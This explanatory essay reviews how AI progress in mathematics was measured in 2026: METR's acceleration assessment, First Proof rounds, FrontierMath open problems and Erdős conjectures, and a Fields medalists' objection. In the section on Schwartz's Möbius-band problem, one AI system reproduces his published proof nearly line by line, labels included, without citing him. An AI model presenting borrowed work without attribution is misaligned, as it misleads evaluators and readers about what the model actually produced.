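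In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an outside assessor, access to training records, scores of unreleased models, forecasts and staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that work done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

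Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. But the evidence had several plausible readings, and outside readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one without seeing it.

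The assessment did not provide a new upper bound either. Cotra, who was not one of the investigators, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. The METR researcher had foreseen this difficulty with all the substitutes, which can replace failed tasks as evidence of safety only while models are below the danger level. A more accurate measurement of a model above that level would be a reason for alarm.

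## Unsolved mathematical problems as tests

One alternative to METR's costly long tasks is to give models work that nobody has done. Unsolved mathematical problems suit this well because they are precise and experts or software can check a solution.

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. But the tester has no answer key, so somebody has to check each solution from scratch. The only human baseline is that people have tried and failed. A failure is hard to interpret, since the problem may have no solution of the kind the test asks for. Each problem can be used only once, because later models may train on the published solution.

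### First Proof

First Proof, a project that 11 mathematicians began in early 2026, avoids some of these difficulties by using problems that a mathematician has solved but whose solutions are not yet published. For the first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) took ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, and most were lemmas, the intermediate steps in a larger proof. They posted the questions with encrypted answers in February, gave anyone interested about a week to try them, and released the answers on the 13th.

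Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that public models solved two of the ten problems in the team's trials, and that outsiders who linked several models added only one more. OpenAI's unreleased model solved about five and Google DeepMind's system about six. Together they solved as many as eight, at least in part. It wasn't clear how much people had helped. OpenAI, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), acknowledged that its researchers had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and had picked the best of several attempts on some problems.

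For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves and accepted only public models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Contributors kept their problems away from AI services, except those that promised not to store the data, and wrote down in advance how new and difficult their proofs were. Each system got 24 hours and no help. Thirty experts then graded the answers, which were labelled with animal names to hide which system had written them. An answer passed if any remaining errors were so easy to fix that nobody would need to check the correction.

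One problem showed that published work can reveal part of an unpublished answer. Richard Schwartz had earlier proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined end to end with a half twist, must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he restated the question for a different kind of surface so that a model couldn't just cite his theorem. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. One followed his proof line by line in places, including his labels, without citing him. Adapting the proof takes real mathematical skill, but it is weaker evidence of originality than the new argument one system used to solve a problem about a random process.

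Human effort was a poor guide to which problems would be hard for AI. The problem about a random process had taken its three authors four to five weeks. Larry Guth's geometry problem had taken him about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of the human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
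| Who ran the AI systems | participants | organisers | organisers |
| Problems solved by OpenAI's model | about 5 (unreleased model) | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Problems solved by the best system | about 6 (Google DeepMind) | 7 (ProofCouncil) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |
| Problems solved by at least one system | about 8 | 7 | 10 |

According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), an academic team's harness called ProofCouncil combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October. First Proof (2026) gives its cost as $1,888 for the ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none of the problems.

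The October round also deducted marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to report when they had no solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five of the problems and got three of the other five right.

### FrontierMath's open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems lists problems that nobody had solved when Epoch added them. Mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of three mathematicians rates how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four tiers. A problem in the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in mathematics.

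A program can check a proposed answer to each problem. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many to search, but a computer can check a proposed answer in moments by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

Checking answers with a program saves paying experts to read proofs, but it excludes most of mathematics, where the usual goal is to prove a general statement rather than to find an object. The program can also be faulty. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. If the object doesn't exist, no answer can pass, and Epoch estimates that this is true of between 10 and 40 percent of the problems. Epoch retires a problem once AI has solved it, because a later AI solution wouldn't be a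 new discovery. For this reason, it doesn't give models percentage scores.

The number of problems counted as solved by AI depends on how credit is divided between people and AI. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced in March that AI had proved a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* logs later changes. In August, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a team of three people and Claude reported a solution. It credited people with solving another problem because the authors couldn't separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September, it introduced the label "human + AI" and applied it to several of the 50 problems.

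Epoch also removed Brian's problem in July after deciding it wasn't notable enough, and had earlier removed another problem that had an AI-generated solution. Both decisions may have been right, but if a test-maker examines a problem's importance more closely once AI has solved it, the list will tend to undercount AI's successes.

### Keeping count of the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found the solutions in older papers. The website had listed the problems as "open" only because Bloom didn't know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different ability from proving something new.

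Real solutions soon followed. The mathematician Terence Tao dates the first one that AI found on its own to 4 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Tao warned that people publicise successes but rarely failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of attempts puts the success rate at 1 to 2 percent, with most successes on the easier problems.

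Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a fixed test to deal with this. Bloom chose from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal, and the team turned them into 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so no referee is needed. The drawback is that a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean.

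Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two. It resolved three more in further attempts that cost over $220,000 in total. One of these three concerned sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

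### Running several models on one batch

A new model's score on an old batch is unreliable because the model may have been trained on the solutions. Comparing scores on different batches is unreliable too. OpenAI's model scored five in June and seven in October, but the October problems could have longer proofs. With only ten problems per batch, scores also vary by chance. A model with a constant 60 percent chance of solving each problem would score at least two points higher on its second batch about a quarter of the time.

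The remedy is to run several generations of models on each batch before anyone publishes the solutions. Suppose the June model had also tried the October problems and solved only three. The newer model's lead would then be four problems instead of two, and the June model's lower score on the October batch would suggest that this batch was harder.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the same conjectures. Astra resolved two, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. This is good evidence that the ability was new, although a difference of two successes is small.

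First Proof didn't rerun its June systems in October. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems in June had cost only $117, so the main expense of a rerun would have been the experts' time. Lean removes that expense by checking proofs automatically, but the tester still has to rerun the older models before developers withdraw them.

If some models were trained after some of the conjectures were resolved, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping those conjectures and comparing all the models on the rest. This prevents contamination, but it leaves only problems that earlier models missed, which biases the comparison much as the filtering of Humanity's Last Exam did.

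### Did smaller results foretell the famous ones?

AI solved lesser problems some months before the famous ones:

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 January | First Erdős problem that AI solved on its own |
| February | Unreleased models solve up to eight First Proof problems |
| 20 May | OpenAI announces that AI has disproved the unit distance conjecture |
| 1 August | OpenAI announces results on ten open problems |
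| 6 October | OpenAI releases hundreds more |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 23 November | Proofs that VP ≠ VNP |

Erdős's unit distance conjecture is that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The January results gave only weak warning that AI would disprove it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved by then were obscure, and small changes to known techniques were enough to solve them. The unit distance conjecture was famous, and many mathematicians had written papers on it. In January, Tao thought that even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of AI's reach.

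The low success rate was also easy to mistake for failure. A developer can try every problem on a list, and a rate of 1 percent on 652 problems means six or seven solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 that the model had tried. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved. Even so, the release included 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had rated the most important in mathematics.

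The November results had much clearer forerunners. VP ≠ VNP concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. The theorem implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of the grid's size as the grid grows. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the results announced in August included new lower limits on the computation needed to calculate the permanent. One of these limits grew a little more slowly than the fourth power of the grid's size, which was far from the full theorem, but AI was clearly making progress on the relevant question.

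Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* on 13 September that AI was resolving major open questions on its own and that he expected the trend to continue for another year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that ten weeks later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with unreleased Claude models. People following the smaller results had good reason by then to expect AI to solve more famous problems, but they could not tell which ones or when.

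The fixed lists gave less warning than they could have, partly because they mostly tested public models on small budgets. Astra's score of two out of 68 suggested that most of the important problems would stay unsolved for a while, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* records that OpenAI's October release solved many of them. The first round of First Proof had shown the gap between public and unreleased models in February, when unreleased models solved about eight problems and public ones three. The organisers admitted only public models from June onwards, which made the test much cleaner but meant that it no longer showed what the companies could already do.

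### The Fields medalists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that AI companies were harming mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, the real goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

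Mathematicians value famous problems largely because people have had to develop new ideas to solve them. If AI produces a proof that nobody understands, the problem is no longer open, and the ideas may be hard to recover. This concern is close to the usual complaint about fitting systems to a benchmark. The First Proof referees found that AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones. In October, only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

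OpenAI released its hundreds of results less than four weeks after the declaration. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* defends the practice the medalists criticised, without mentioning them. OpenAI says it needs to keep testing its models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for scientists. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to publish the results, and promised to fund workshops on understanding them. These steps answer part of the complaint, though the workshops will come after the problems have been used up.

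Litt had given a different answer in the spring. He imagined a library of every possible proof and argued that mathematicians would be delighted and start reading, because their job is to understand things. He may be right about established mathematicians, but a student who hopes to build a reputation by solving a known problem has more to lose.

The objection applies much less to First Proof, because the contributors have already solved and understood their own problems. Tao, who signed the declaration, helped lead a team that entered the June round, and Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) cites First Proof as independent evidence of what AI can do. Unpublished lemmas are also easier to replace than famous open problems like the Riemann hypothesis, since a mathematician might produce a few suitable lemmas each year.
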